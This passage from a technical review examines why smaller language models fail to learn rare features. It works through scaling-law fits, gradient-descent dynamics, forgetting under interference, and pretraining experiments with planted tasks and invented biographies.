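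Measuring in bits also shows how much more a model gains per bit from storing a rule than from memorising instances. If the task of ordering 100 words has share $f$, each of its 10,000 pairs has share $f/10{,}000$, so a bit used to memorise one answer saves only that much. Each of the roughly 525 bits in the hidden order saves about $f/525$, or 19 times as much. A model might therefore have room for the rule at a much smaller size than it would need for the instances, although training may need some instances to find the rule.

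Gu and colleagues also assume that facts and web text share no information. Where they overlap, the bits that store web text would also store part of the facts, so the threshold should be lower.

### Skills that appear one at a time

Neither theory includes the number of examples. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) considered both the number of examples and model size. They proposed that a model learns indivisible pieces, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or the skill of continuing a number sequence. In their theory, models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the $k$th quantum's frequency of use is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

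If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta, and its loss falls as a power of model size with exponent $\alpha$, as in the utility ranking. For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a model needs at least $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. With $D$ observations, it can learn only quanta whose share of the data is at least $\tau/D$. The number of quanta learned then grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss falls as a power of $D$ with the smaller exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

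They tested this on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 100 random bits and a label identifying one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three bits, and the network must predict whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Knowing which bits matter for one subtask doesn't help with another. The $k$-th most common subtask has a share of the data proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so the most common makes up about a third of the data and the rarest about one observation in 17,000.

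Michaud and colleagues first varied the size of the network, from 10 to 500 hidden units, and trained on fresh batches of 20,000 examples for 200,000 steps. This gave the rarest subtask about 230,000 examples, again plenty. They then fixed the network at a width large enough not to limit performance and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. In the smallest set, the expected number of examples of the rarest subtask is below one.

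The average loss fell smoothly in both experiments, but each subtask went from unsolved to solved around a particular network size or amount of data, roughly in order from most to least common. The order was noisier when network size was the limit, possibly because the random starting parameters influenced which subtasks a small network learned.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients. The theory implied that group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about $-1.08$. The measured exponent was $-1.24$, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but tests it only weakly. They also found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes rather than at one. Either most predictions rely on many quanta,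 or the quanta are not discrete. The idea of a critical size fits something narrow, such as one fact, better than it fits a broad ability.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived formulas for this kind of problem. Their equations treat each skill separately, so progress on one does not affect another. They adjusted the equations to fit a two-layer network trained on a single parity skill, with 3 relevant bits out of 32. That network needed about 800 examples and about 4 hidden units. With the same two numbers, the equations predicted fairly well when a network would acquire each of five skills with unequal shares.

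The predictions failed in two ways. When a skill has only a few examples, the equations predict that the network will partly learn it, but real networks learned less than predicted and then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples as noise in the more common skills. Small networks also sometimes used their units for a rarer skill and missed a more common one, so a single training run strongly tends to follow the utility order but does not always do so.

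### Enough examples and enough utility

A feature must therefore meet two conditions. Its count $fD$ must reach the minimum that the learner needs, and its utility must exceed the threshold for the model's size. The numbers from Nam and colleagues show how differently the two behave. In one of their settings, the rarest of the five skills has a share of about 4.5%. If each skill takes 4 units and 800 examples, the predictions for that skill are:

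| Hidden units | Training examples | Examples of the rarest skill | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 million | about 450,000 | not learned |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 450 | about one-third learned |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | about 900 | learned |
| 20 | 20,000 | about 900 | learned |

The 16-unit network has no capacity left after learning the four more common skills, and more data of the same kind won't change that. The 1,000-unit network has plenty of capacity but too few examples, so making it even wider won't help.

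Raising the feature's share helps meet both conditions. If developers instead add only common data, the number of rare examples stays the same but the feature's utility falls, and a model of fixed size may lose a feature it would otherwise have kept.

Michaud and colleagues point out that the conditions are not really independent, because larger networks learn more from each example. Extra size could therefore lower both the threshold share and the number of examples needed.

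### Could unlimited data make up for size?

Huang and colleagues also argue from the loss curves of real language models that a small model misses part of the data even after infinite training. Their starting point is a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs. With $P$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens, it is

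$$L(P,D) = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Training takes computation roughly proportional to $PD$, so for a fixed amount of computation there is a best balance between model size and data, and a model trained at that balance is called compute-optimal.

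Huang and colleagues write that the avoidable loss, the part above $E$, falls as $P^{-0.34}$ for compute-optimal models and as $P^{-0.46}$ for models with infinite data. They conclude from the larger second exponent that size itself brings a gain.

These exponents do not match the original fit, in which $\alpha$ is 0.34 and $\beta$ is 0.28. In the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.46 is the rate at which the best model size grows with the computing budget. The 0.51 that Huang and colleagues give for $\beta$ is likewise a rate at which the best amount of data grows.

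The formula itself gives a simpler relation between the two curves. On a fixed budget, a model 1% larger trains on about 1% less data. At the best compromise, the gain from size and the loss from data cancel, which means that

$$\frac{\alpha A}{P^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

(*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the derivation step by step.) The data term is then $\alpha/\beta$ times the size term, so the avoidable loss is

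$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Bigr)\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} \;\text{ for a compute-optimal model, and }\; \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} \;\text{ with infinite data.}$$

Both curves have the exponent $\alpha$ and differ only by a constant factor. A smaller model with infinite data can match a compute-optimal one if it is smaller by a factor of at most

$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha} .$$

The original exponents give this limit as about 10. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents give about 7. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit for C4, a different collection of web text, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data again.

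| Fit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Limit on how many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | about 10 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | about 7 |
| C4 web text, 2023 | 0.353 | 0.353 | about 7 |
| Refit, 2026 | 0.351 | 0.459 | about 5 |

Huang and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds, although the exponents behind it are wrong. Depending on the fit, the smallest model that could match the loss of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model, given unlimited data, has between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The conclusion depends only on the infinite-data loss continuing to fall as models grow. With the exponents that Huang and colleagues quote, the limit would increase with model size, whereas in the standard formula it is the same for all sizes.

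A smaller model within the limit may still need too much data to catch up in practice. By the corrected fit, a model half the size of the compute-optimal one needs about 2.5 times as much data. A model one-fifth the size needs about 70 times as much, and a model one-sixth the size needs about 700 times as much.

Infinite data is also far outside the range of any experiment. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to training runs that used little computation, predicted the loss of runs that used much more, but less accurately as the gap in computation widened. *Skaling* (2026) presents a formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other, and it mostly extrapolates better than the Chinchilla formula. If that form is closer to the truth, the limit could be quite different from 5 to 10.

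A gap in average loss also doesn't reveal which features are missing. The smaller model might lack some rare features entirely, as the utility theorem predicts, or it might be slightly worse at everything. A feature that appears once in ten million tokens and saves 10 bits each time lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit. The losses that Besiroglu and colleagues read off the graph are accurate to about 0.01, so a model could lack thousands of such features without visibly changing the curve.

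## Theory of training: how gradient descent learns a rare feature slowly and then loses it

Theories of capacity describe the result of training if it finds the best parameters for the model's size. They don't cover how long that takes or what happens to a partly learned feature during training. Under plain gradient descent, an average step moves the model only slightly towards learning a rare feature, and the steps between examples of that feature can undo the progress.

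### Learning time and share

The slow-down already appears in about the simplest language model possible. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone. The model is a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and an observation affects only the row for its current word. With a squared-error loss, an average step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in the row for a word of share $f$ by $1-\eta f$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. After $t$ steps, the fraction of the error that remains is

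$$(1-\eta f)^t \approx e^{-\eta f t} .$$

The error therefore halves every $0.69/(\eta f)$ steps, and a word with a tenth of the share takes ten times as long.

A higher learning rate $\eta$ would help the model learn rare words faster, but the most common word limits how high it can go. If $f$ is a word's share of the training data, then once $\eta f$ exceeds 2 for the most common word, each step overshoots so far that the error grows. Kunstner and Bach set $\eta$ to $1/f$ for the most common word, so the model learns that word in a single step. Under Zipf's law, the word of rank 10,000 then still has 37% of its error left after 10,000 steps.

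They also showed that Zipf's law is the worst power law for this method. To cut the avoidable loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows roughly as $d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$ for a vocabulary of $d$ words. Doubling the vocabulary nearly doubles the time needed to cut the loss to a tenth. If frequencies fell as the inverse square of rank instead, the size of a large vocabulary would make no difference, because a few words would account for most of the loss. The prediction held up well on real web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the updates, reduce the penalty.)

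The table has no hidden layer and so no width to vary. Nam and colleagues have equations for a model that does have a size, namely the number of skills it has room for. If $\rho$ is the fraction of a skill that the model has learned and $S$ is the size of the correct output, then

$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{1+\bigl(\tfrac{1}{\rho(0)}-1\bigr)\,e^{-2\eta f S t}} .$$

The model's size does not appear in this formula. Share and time appear only as the product $ft$, so a skill with a tenth of the share follows the same S-shaped curve stretched over ten times as many steps. A real network must build a skill before strengthening it, and Nam and colleagues had to slow the formula by a factor of 22 to fit a two-layer network trained on one skill. With that single adjustment, the formula predicted when such a network would learn each of five skills with unequal shares. A transformer, the type of network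 behind most language models, gave an equivalent result.

In these models, a rarer feature takes more steps to learn but the same number of examples. If a feature with share $f$ of the data takes $c/f$ steps to learn and each batch has $B$ observations, the model trains on $fB \times c/f = cB$ examples of it, whatever the value of $f$. Longer training on the same mixture is therefore enough to learn a rare feature, unless the model lacks the capacity.

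### Long waits and sudden jumps

In Kunstner and Bach's table, the error starts to fall at once. A network with a hidden layer often makes no visible progress for a long time and then improves abruptly, because one of its units first has to find the feature. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, worked out how long the search takes. Their target is a sum of many features, each of which depends on a single direction in a $d$-dimensional input, and the network trains on one fresh example per step. Let $a$ be a feature's strength and $c$ the squared overlap between its direction and that of a unit. The overlap is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. In the simplest case, while $c$ is small,

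$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx 8a\,c^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/c_0 - 8at} .$$

The overlap rises sharply as $t$ approaches $1/(8ac_0)$. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically starts with an overlap of about 0.001. The overlap reaches 0.002 after half the waiting time, 0.01 after 90% of it and 0.1 after 99%, so a network checked halfway through would appear to be learning nothing.

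The wait before a network learns a feature is inversely proportional to the feature's strength, so the network usually learns strong features before weak ones. If the $p$th feature has strength $p^{-\beta}$, the network learns it after a time proportional to $p^{\beta}$. A network with $m$ units eventually learns $m$ features, up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the utility ranking. The network learns each feature in a separate jump, but the jumps add up to a smooth loss curve, as in Michaud and colleagues' experiments. A smooth average loss is therefore no evidence that a model is gradually learning any particular rare feature.

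A feature's strength is not quite the same as its share of the data, since every feature in this model contributes to every example. Chance variation between examples also matters more for a weak feature. Ren and colleagues have to lower the learning rate to keep this noise from overwhelming the signal, and the number of examples needed to learn the feature then grows as the inverse square of its strength. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) has the same inverse-square rule for a hierarchical target and a different learning method.

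### One unit and two tasks

Nothing in these models makes a network lose a rare feature it has learned. Forgetting requires parameters that serve more than one purpose, but in the table each word has its own row, and in Ren and colleagues' analysis the network has enough units for all the features it learns. Interference occurs when updates for common data move the parameters that a rare feature needs. Retention is how much of what the model learned from a rare example survives until the model sees the next one.

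Huang and colleagues show the mechanism with a single unit and two tasks. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and its weight vector has length 1. A weight vector along $a$ solves the common task, and one along $b$, perpendicular to $a$, solves the rare task. If the weight vector makes an angle $\theta$ with $a$, the loss is $\sin^2\theta$ on the common task and $\cos^2\theta$ on the rare one. A training step on the common task changes $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\sin 2\theta$, and a step on the rare task changes it to $\theta + \eta\sin 2\theta$.

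Suppose that the unit has almost settled on the common task and a rare example turns it to a small angle $\theta_0$. For small angles, $\sin 2\theta$ is about $2\theta$, so each common step multiplies the angle by $1-2\eta$. After a gap of $G$ common steps, the fraction of $\theta_0$ that survives is

$$(1-2\eta)^G \approx e^{-2\eta G} .$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, 82% of the angle remains after 100 common steps and 8% remains after 1,280. The improvement on the rare task depends on the square of the angle, so 67% of the improvement remains after 100 steps and only 0.6% after 1,280.

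Rare steps turn the unit back toward the rare task, so this decay alone doesn't explain why the unit never learns it. When steps are small, each rare step adds $2\eta$ to the logarithm of $\tan\theta$ and each common step subtracts $2\eta$. If 90% of the steps are common, the logarithm falls by an average of $1.6\eta$ per step, regardless of their order. Where the unit ends up therefore depends on the shares of rare and common steps, while the gap between rare steps determines how far it swings back and forth along the way.

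Huang and colleagues also simulated this competition with shares of 90% and 10%. A single unit aligned with the common task. When they added a second unit, each specialised in one task, and alignment with the rare task rose to nearly 1 and stayed there.

### How width weakens the pull of common tasks

With more units, the common tasks can reach a low loss and still leave room. Huang and colleagues proved a limit on how strongly the common tasks can then move the encoder:

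$$\lVert G_{\text{common}} \rVert \;\le\; 2\sqrt{u_{\max}\,\delta} .$$

The left side is the size of the common tasks' combined gradient. On the right, $u_{\max}$ is the highest utility among their features, and $\delta$ is the loss they could still remove, weighted by share. Common tasks move the encoder only through what it does not yet capture, so the limit on their gradient halves when $\delta$ falls to a quarter of its value. If there is only one common task and its $j$th feature has strength $1/j^2$, the best encoder of width $N$ leaves $\delta$ at about $1/N$, so the limit is about $2/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.2 at width 100.

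The bound does not fully explain why narrow networks forget. Once the encoder is optimal for the common tasks alone, their gradient is zero at every width, including 1. When a rare example moves the encoder away from that optimum, the gradient from the common tasks moves it back. How strongly it does so depends on the weakest feature those tasks could lose.

Huang and colleagues' condition for displacing that feature is the one behind the critical width: the rare feature must have the higher utility. The same formula gives the speed. Let $\theta$ now be the angle by which the encoder's weakest common direction has turned towards the rare feature. For small angles, an average training step changes it by

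$$\Delta\theta \approx 2\eta\,(u_{\text{rare}} - u_{\text{weakest}})\,\theta .$$

During a gap there are no rare examples, so only the second term remains, and the angle shrinks to a fraction $e^{-2\eta G u_{\text{weakest}}}$ of its value at the start of the gap. For a single unit, $u_{\text{weakest}}$ is 1. A wider encoder also holds weaker common features, so the pull against the rare feature is smaller.

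Take the earlier example in which a common task has features of strength $1/j^2$, a rare task makes up 0.25% of observations, and the critical width is 20. With a learning rate of 0.001, the formulas give:

| Width | Utility of the weakest common feature | Angle kept after 1,280 common steps | Angle after a million steps on the full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975 | 8% | practically zero |
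| 10 | 0.0100 | 97% | less than a millionth of its starting size |
| 19 | 0.0028 | 99.3% | 59% of its starting size |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 99.7% | 16 times its starting size |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 99.97% | about 120 times its starting size |

At width 10, the encoder loses 3% of the angle across a long gap, while the rare examples add only about 0.6% over the same period, so the encoder eventually returns to the common task. Huang and colleagues describe this as the update-and-forget loop. It occurs at any width below the critical one, though close to that width the drift is so slow that it might not be noticeable in a short training run.

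Width cannot strengthen the rare feature's pull. Even if the weakest common feature had no utility, the angle in this example would grow only about 150-fold in a million steps, because the rare feature's share of the data limits that growth. A wide network stops losing what it has learned, but still learns a rarer feature more slowly.

In networks with 32 tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the loss left over on the common tasks with how well the network learned the rarest task. The common tasks were the smallest group that made up 80% of observations, which was between two and six tasks. When the leftover loss was above the predicted threshold, the encoder captured no more of the rarest task than a random encoder would. Below the threshold, the amount captured rose steeply to nearly all of it. This held for four distributions of shares. However, they varied the leftover loss by changing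 the width, which also changes the room available for the rare task, so these results do not isolate interference as the cause.

### Changing the gap at a constant share

To test this more directly, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for $G$ steps and then delivered all the missed examples in one batch. The task made up about 0.06% of observations in every run. With batches of 512, a gap of 64 steps put about 20 rare examples in that batch, and a gap of 1,280 steps put about 400. The networks ranged from 32 to 256 units wide, well below and well above the critical width for the task's strongest feature, which is about 115 according to the utility ranking.

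Narrow networks learned a little of the rare task from each special batch. When the gaps between these batches were long, they lost nearly all of it before the next batch, so they learned the task only when the gaps were short. Wide networks kept much of each gain, so their signal for the rare task accumulated over training. At every width, networks trained with longer gaps retained less of the rare task at the end, but the decline was far steeper in narrow networks. The gap had little effect on the common tasks.

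The researchers repeated the experiment with tasks of unequal complexity, making the rarest task also the most complex. The widest networks again retained this task, and the narrowest never learned it. Networks of medium width learned it only when the gap was short.

This is good evidence that wider networks retain more between rare batches, but weaker evidence that the gap itself determines what a network eventually learns. In the theory, if steps are small, the encoder depends only on the total amount of training on each task, at any width. The order of training makes no lasting difference, so something the theory leaves out must explain why the gap mattered in the experiment.

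The optimiser could partly explain the effect of long gaps. Huang and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and capped the size of the gradient, so a batch with 20 times as many rare examples doesn't move the parameters 20 times as far. The runs with long gaps had the same number of rare examples but far fewer updates containing them, so they may have learned less in total even before any forgetting. Running the same schedule with plain gradient descent and small steps would help separate this reduced learning from forgetting.

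### When extra width does not reduce forgetting

Huang and colleagues' theory assumes a linear encoder and tasks that have no features in common. In real networks, how much the common data disturbs a rare feature also depends on how much the two rely on the same units. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves that when a simplified language model trains on a repeated sequence and then on other text, how much it forgets depends on the number of steps spent on the other text and on how similar the units' activity is across examples. But overlap can also help, because updates from a common task that uses the rare feature maintain it.

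Evidence on nonlinear networks comes mostly from sequential training, where a network learns one task and then the next without revisiting earlier ones. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) attributed wide networks' reduced forgetting to lazy training, in which the parameters of a very wide network barely move from where they started. Learning a new task therefore shifts them only a short distance from the solution to the old one.

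Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, found that this benefit of width depends on how developers scale the network. They trained image networks of different widths on successive groups of image classes. With a standard way of setting the starting parameters and learning rate, wider networks were lazier, meaning that their internal features changed less, and they forgot less. With maximal update parameterisation, which keeps the degree of feature change the same at every width, extra width did not reduce forgetting. The researchers think this explains why earlier studies disagreed, including one in which longer training removed the advantage of wide networks.

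These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the settings differ. In sequential training, the network still has to learn everything about the new task, so the gradient can be large at any width. In pretraining on a mixture, the common data recurs, and a wide network may have already learned most of it. Width should help with rare features to the extent that it reduces how much the common data changes the network. Even a wide network still has much to learn from the common data early in training or just after a switch to a new kind of text.

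Lazy training is also a poor remedy if the rare feature is new and the network has to construct it. Graldi and colleagues got the best final accuracy from an intermediate setting, where the network changed its features enough to learn the new tasks but not so much that it lost the old ones.

### Lucky starting points

Width can also help before any forgetting happens. A network's units start with random parameters, so a wider network is more likely to have a unit that starts close to a useful feature. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this with a single sparse parity task like those in Michaud and colleagues' experiments. Only $k$ of the $n$ input bits affect the output, and the learner has to find out which ones from random examples. Knowing only some of those $k$ bits doesn't help to predict the output.

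If 4 of 50 bits matter, there are 230,300 possible combinations, and about 25 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. Gradient descent is much less efficient. Edelman and colleagues proved that, when its gradients are noisy, it fails on at least one problem of this kind unless the product of parameters, steps and examples is roughly as large as the number of combinations. More of one can therefore make up for a shortage of another.

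They then proved that a two-layer network can make this trade between width and examples. Each unit starts out connected to $s$ randomly chosen bits. The chance that these include all $k$ relevant ones is roughly $(s/n)^k$, and a unit that has them needs on the order of $s^{k-1}$ examples to pick them out, rather than $n^{k-1}$. A smaller $s$ makes such units rarer but lets each learn from fewer examples. When $k$ is 4, halving $s$ means the network must be about 16 times as wide but needs only an eighth as many examples.

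Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern across about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 units and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets, and extra width never made success less likely. Results were similar with ordinary starting parameters, in which every unit connects to every bit. Wider networks also almost always did better on smaller subsets of 16 real tabular datasets.

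The size of the advantage depends on how the units are initialized. In Ren and colleagues' model, learning a feature takes less time if the unit closest to it starts with a larger overlap. With ordinary random directions, the largest overlap grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so going from 100 units to 10,000 roughly halves the learning time in their simplest case.

Lucky starts matter for rare features because they reduce the number of examples training needs, though not the number required to determine the answer. For sparse parities the gap between these two numbers is very large, so greater width could help a lot. An arbitrary fact, such as someone's birthday, has no hidden combination to find, so there is less reason to expect this kind of help. Edelman and colleagues also trained each network on one problem at a time, so they did not test whether a lucky unit would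 survive competition from more common tasks.

The theories of Ren and Huang and their colleagues also assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, removed that assumption. Their target network has many features of declining strength, and the learner gets a fixed number of noisy examples. Using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous but agree with simulations, they found that the data reveal a feature only if

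$$\frac{D}{d}\cdot\frac{v^2}{\text{noise}+\text{remaining error}}$$

exceeds a threshold. Here $D$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of inputs and $v$ the feature's strength. Features that the learner has not yet found add to the remaining error and act as noise, so finding the strong ones makes the weaker ones easier to detect. If the $i$th feature has strength proportional to $1/i$, four times as much data doubles the number of features that any learner can recover.

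Nguyen and Barbier then trained networks of different widths on a target with 100 features. Test error fell as width increased, up to about the number of features that could be learned from the data, and then rose. The widest networks used their extra units to fit noise. Edelman and colleagues found no such harm from extra width, possibly because their examples had no errors and there was only one rule to learn. When a rare feature has few examples, a wider network may therefore learn it from less data or overfit the examples, depending on how noisy they are and how much else the network still has to learn.

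## Pretraining experiments with planted tasks and facts

To test the theories on a language model, researchers need to know how often a rare feature appears in its training text. Natural features are too varied in form to count reliably. An addition may appear in digits, in words or in the columns of a table, and a search for one form misses the others. Researchers therefore invent a feature that occurs nowhere else and plant it in ordinary text at a rate they choose. They can then vary the rate or the model's size, and whatever the model learns about the feature must come from the planted examples.

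A drawback of this method is that planted features are probably harder to learn than natural ones that make up the same share of the training data. Misra and Mahowald's models learned "a beautiful five days" partly from related phrases, but ordinary text contains little that is related to an invented feature.

### Two invented tasks in web text

Huang and colleagues trained five models with the OLMo design on Dolma, an open collection of training text. They call the models 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, though the actual parameter counts run from 7 million to 4.7 billion. The models differ mainly in width, but the smallest also has 8 layers instead of 16. All five trained on the same text in the same order, for up to 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 batches.

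The planted tasks use 100 tokens, chosen at random and secretly numbered from 0 to 99. An instance consists of two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two other random words, which stand for true and false. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means that "address" has a lower number than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the answer is the token whose number is the sum of the other two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible instances, half for training and half for testing.

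A planted instance replaces the first few tokens of a training sequence. The researchers varied the rate from about 1,000 instances per batch to one every ten batches. Over 50,000 batches, that gives:

| Planting rate | Instances in the whole run | Average exposures per training instance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per batch | 50 million | 10,000 |
| 100 per batch | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 10 per batch | 500,000 | 100 |
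| 1 per batch | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1 every 10 batches | 5,000 | 1 |

(The paper also gives the rates as fractions, but these do not seem to share one unit. The highest fraction is about 325,000 times the lowest, while the rates in the table differ by a factor of 10,000.)

At 10 to 100 instances per batch, size mostly affected how quickly a model learned the comparison task. When Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the task against its loss on ordinary text, all sizes followed roughly the same curve. A small model was about as good at the comparisons as a large model with the same loss on ordinary text, but it needed more training to reach that loss.

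At one instance per batch, the smaller models kept up with the larger ones at first, but then their loss on the task stopped falling, one size after another, at different levels. Larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of computation. A batch takes about 3.7 times as much computation for the 4B model as for the 1B model, so at equal computation the 4B model has trained on only about a quarter as many planted instances. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to explain why the smaller models did worse.

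The small models had not trained too briefly either, by the usual standard of about 20 tokens per parameter for a compute-optimal model. With the full 210 billion tokens, the 4B model would get about 45 tokens per parameter and the 20M model about 7,300.

The larger models learned the rules in addition to the instances. They answered correctly on pairs that Huang and colleagues had held out of training, so on the comparison task they must have worked out the hidden order. Modular addition was harder. Only the larger models learned its rule, and only at the higher planting rates. They did so by grokking, which means they first memorised the training instances and then, after much more training, started to answer new ones correctly.

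Neither task needs much storage. Memorising the 5,000 training answers takes 5,000 bits for the comparison task and about 33,000 bits for the addition task. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model can hold about 14 million bits. If capacity was the obstacle, it was because those bits were more useful for ordinary text, as the theory of capacity predicts.

To see whether their planting rates were realistic, the researchers tracked two natural tasks in the same models. One was to complete "it has increased from [number] to" with a larger number, and the other was to add two numbers below 100. They searched the training text for these phrases to get a lower limit on how often each task occurs. The models learned the planted comparison task and the two natural tasks in order of frequency. This suggests that the planted tasks are not especially strange, although the natural tasks surely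 also occur in wordings the search missed.

The learning rate may have exaggerated the effect of size. All five models used the same initial rate of 0.0003, the setting for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In experiments with invented biographies, Gu and colleagues found that a 70-million-parameter model learned more slowly at 0.00025 than at 0.001. A higher rate might have helped the smaller OLMo models, though slow learning alone would not explain why their loss levelled off.

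### Finding the rules inside the models

Huang and colleagues also looked for the rules in the models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. For the comparison task, they took a model that had clearly learned the order of the tokens and searched for a single direction in its activations that encodes a token's place in that order. To test a candidate, they copied the value along that direction from one example into another. If the direction encodes the token's place, the model should answer as though the token had changed. One direction in the first layer passed this test 96% of the time, so the model was in effect representing the order of the 100 tokens along that direction and using it to answer.

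The researchers then measured how well a linear formula could recover the order from each model's activations, using the 50 directions in which the activations vary most. The order was easier to recover and appeared earlier in training in larger models and at higher planting rates. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret because a formula with 50 adjustable weights can reproduce about half of the variation in any ordering of 100 items, even a meaningless one, if it is scored on the items used to fit it.

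Networks that learn modular addition tend to represent numbers as positions on a circle, using waves that repeat a whole number of times between 0 and 99. If all the waves contributed equally, each would account for about 2% of the variation in a layer's activations. Huang and colleagues counted a wave as present in a layer if it accounted for at least twice that, then added up the counts across layers. Larger models and higher planting rates again gave more waves. The 4M model was at a disadvantage because it has only half as many layers to count.

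In both tasks, models with more of these features did better on the held-out instances, which confirms that the successful models used a general rule. It doesn't explain why the small models never formed one, since a model that fails the task would lack the features whatever the cause of the failure.

### Does ordinary text erase the planted task?

If forgetting is the cause, the spacing of the instances should matter. Huang and colleagues therefore planted N comparison instances every N batches, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the average was always one instance per batch, the rate at which the small models had got stuck. Short gaps gave almost identical results, but longer ones left the model with a higher loss on the task. With 100 instances every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they learned from each burst, and their loss on test instances fell further.

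This agrees with the experiments on simple networks and has the same weakness. Even if a model forgets nothing, the optimiser may cause it to learn less from one large burst than from the same instances spread out.

The researchers looked for more direct evidence in the gradients of the 1B, 300M and 20M models. They found that the first layer's neurons had the greatest effect on the answers to the comparison task, and selected those with the largest gradients. They then calculated the direction in which these neurons' parameters should move to improve performance on the task, averaged over all 10,000 instances. They split each batch's gradient into a part from the planted instances and a part from ordinary text, and measured the cosine similarity between each part and the task's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and -1 for opposite ones.

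| Model | Whole batch, when it contains planted instances | Ordinary text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | close to 0 |
| 20M | swings widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

According to Kemper's description of the plots (*Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*, 2026), the planted instances gave all three models a similarly clear signal. But ordinary text kept pushing the 20M model's neurons one way or the other along the task's direction, while it barely disturbed those of the larger models. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that there is less interference in larger models.

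Chance could explain much of the difference. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0 and typically deviates from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so random directions overlap more when there are fewer parameters. The 1B model is 2,048 units wide and the 20M model is 192, so each neuron in the larger model has almost 11 times as many connections. If the researchers selected the same number of neurons in each model, chance alone would make the 20M model's values about 3.3 times as spread out. The reported spreads, 0.09 and 0.02, differ by a factor of 4.5, but because they are rounded, the true factor could be anywhere from 3.4 to 6.3.

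Random overlap can still disturb a rare feature, but random pushes go both ways and partly cancel out. The theory of training instead describes a steady pull back towards the common tasks, which would give the 20M model a negative average on the planted task. The reported average is positive, which, taken at face value, means that training on ordinary text slightly helped the task. The error bars are also wide enough that the ranges for the 1B and 300M models overlap, and the 300M model's range reaches zero.

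Cosine similarity also leaves out the size of the gradient, which the theory is about. A better test would compare the size of the ordinary-text gradient along the task's direction with its size along random directions. Until someone runs that test, the spacing experiment is the better evidence for forgetting in language models.

### Invented people

Gu and colleagues planted arbitrary facts instead of rules. They invented people with random names and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were reordered and reworded, so a model could not succeed by memorising one fixed text. The researchers mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence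 such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer. Guessing would score about 0.4% on average.

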